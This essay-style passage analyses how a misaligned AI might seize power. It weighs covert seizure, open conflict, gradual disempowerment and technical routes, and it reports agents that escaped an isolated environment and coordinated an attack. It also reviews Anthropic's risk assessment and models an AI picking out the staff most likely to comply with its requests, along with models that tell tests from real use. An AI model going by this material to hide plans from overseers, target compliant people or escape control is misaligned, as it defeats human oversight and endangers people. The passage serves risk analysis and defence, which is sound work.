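Some AI safety researchers think that a misaligned AI might not think about people at all. They compare humanity with the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built where it grew, not because anyone set out to destroy it. An AI might similarly remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop machinery from rusting, killing everyone as a side effect. An overseer who searched the AI's reasoning for hostile plans would find none, and could raise the alarm only after working out independently what a very complicated plan would do.

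Other researchers reply that people will be watching for an AI that gains power. If it succeeds anyway, the most likely explanation is that it kept them from noticing, so it must have thought about what they would notice. While people can still switch it off, many of the easiest plans, such as asking for more computers, would alert them. If the AI rejects those plans for harder ones, it is probably taking people's reactions into account, or it has been trained to avoid plans that people would stop.

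They also suggest asking the AI whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. A false answer would probably be deliberate, so the AI would have to think about deceiving people. The researchers who expect an indifferent AI doubt that developers can train one to answer from what it knows, rather than give the sort of answer that usually follows such a question. If an AI is much more intelligent than its overseers, they also may not know which questions to ask.

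The disagreement is largely about how powerful the AI would be. Both sides accept that someone can build a house on top of an ant colony without considering the ants' resistance. Those who expect an indifferent AI think a much smaller gap in ability would let it ignore people's resistance. They imagine a capable person in a political dispute with a few dozen far less capable opponents, who hold a couple of meetings and perhaps a small protest. The capable person ignores them and persuades the one or two officials who matter. The example supports the view that the AI could ignore its opponents, but it also shows that understanding the officials is useful.

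Detailed personal data matters little to either side's argument. Even an AI that has to hide may only need to know that people switch off systems that look dangerous, and roughly what looks dangerous to them. Any model trained on ordinary text has this information. More detailed knowledge would help if a particular engineer were the last obstacle, but the plan would then be closer to a covert seizure of power.

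The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far AIs can get by technical means. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and coordinated an attack that lasted several days. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the attack unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, but the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An AI can retry a failed break-in, as these agents could, but it can't easily recover once people have found it unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

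Of the four scenarios, the covert seizure of power makes the heaviest demands on prediction:

| Scenario | Whose responses an AI must foresee | How far ahead | Whether it can correct errors | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert seizure of power | Overseers, and anyone whose help it needs | Months or years | Seldom, because discovery can end the attempt | Digital twins; random inspections; models' knowledge of how people monitor them |
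| Open conflict | Governments, armed forces and publics | Weeks to years | Partly, but it can't undo the decision to fight | Strategic games; forecasting tournaments; past wars |
| Gradual loss of influence | Customers and markets, on average | Days to months | Yes, from sales and other results | Experiments on average responses |
| Technical route | The few people who could stop it early | Hours or days | Yes for technical failures, seldom after discovery | The Hugging Face attack |

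### Whether risk assessments measure prediction

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this conclusion for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

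If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it matters which capabilities Anthropic assessed. No heading in the report's section on misalignment mentions predicting or persuading people. The closest is a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Acting covertly presumably requires some ability to predict what reviewers will notice, so a test of covert capabilities would measure prediction indirectly. But a model could fail such a test because it misjudged the reviewers or because it hid its work badly, and the result might not show which.

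NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* lists the routes to catastrophe in an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. One is influencing government decisions, but the others are mainly technical, such as hiding back doors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. According to Business Standard, METR's tests cover long tasks, software, hacking, acquiring resources, and behaviour that could undermine safety measures. Neither list includes predicting people, though it could contribute to several items on METR's.

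The judgement that capabilities are limited may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Researchers could fairly easily test prediction directly by giving a model a company's past code reviews and asking it which engineers would catch a particular planted flaw. They could then measure how often it was right and how closely its confidence matched its accuracy.

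### Defenders with the same tools

Organisations could use predictions about their staff to protect themselves. In the earlier example, an AI with a strong predictor (r = 0.6) picked the 100 people out of 10,000 it rated most likely to grant its request, and 48% of them would have complied. An organisation with the same predictor could require a second signature from the 500 people rated most likely to comply. If the AI had to turn to the next 100 people on the list, only about 20% would comply, and its chance of succeeding before exposure would fall from 82% to 55%. The rule would also mean extra paperwork for about 345 people who would have refused anyway.

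An organisation can also collect better data than an attacker. It can send its staff fake requests and record who complies, whereas a rogue AI would risk exposure every time it tried this. But the results would need careful protection, because a list of the employees most likely to comply would be very useful to a rogue AI that stole it.

Developers can also predict an AI's behaviour by restarting the model from the same point hundreds of times and counting how often it misbehaves, as Anthropic did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software project. This doesn't work on people, since nobody can rerun the technician's day. Replaying models could reduce the imbalance in foresight that makes war more likely in Goldstein's model. The method works less well if a model can tell a test from the real thing, and according to Kumari, Anthropic admits that its models may do this more consistently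 than researchers think.

Bales notes that AI might help people detect phishing e-mails and disinformation, and might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, but he sets these possibilities aside to focus on what could go wrong. Barak and Edelman rely on such defences when they argue that a rogue AI would have to defeat people who have AI helpers. These defences would probably help most against a covert seizure of power, where one alert engineer can end the attempt. They could make a gradual loss of influence worse, because a government that relied on AI to forecast and manage its citizens' reactions would have one less reason to ask them what they wanted.
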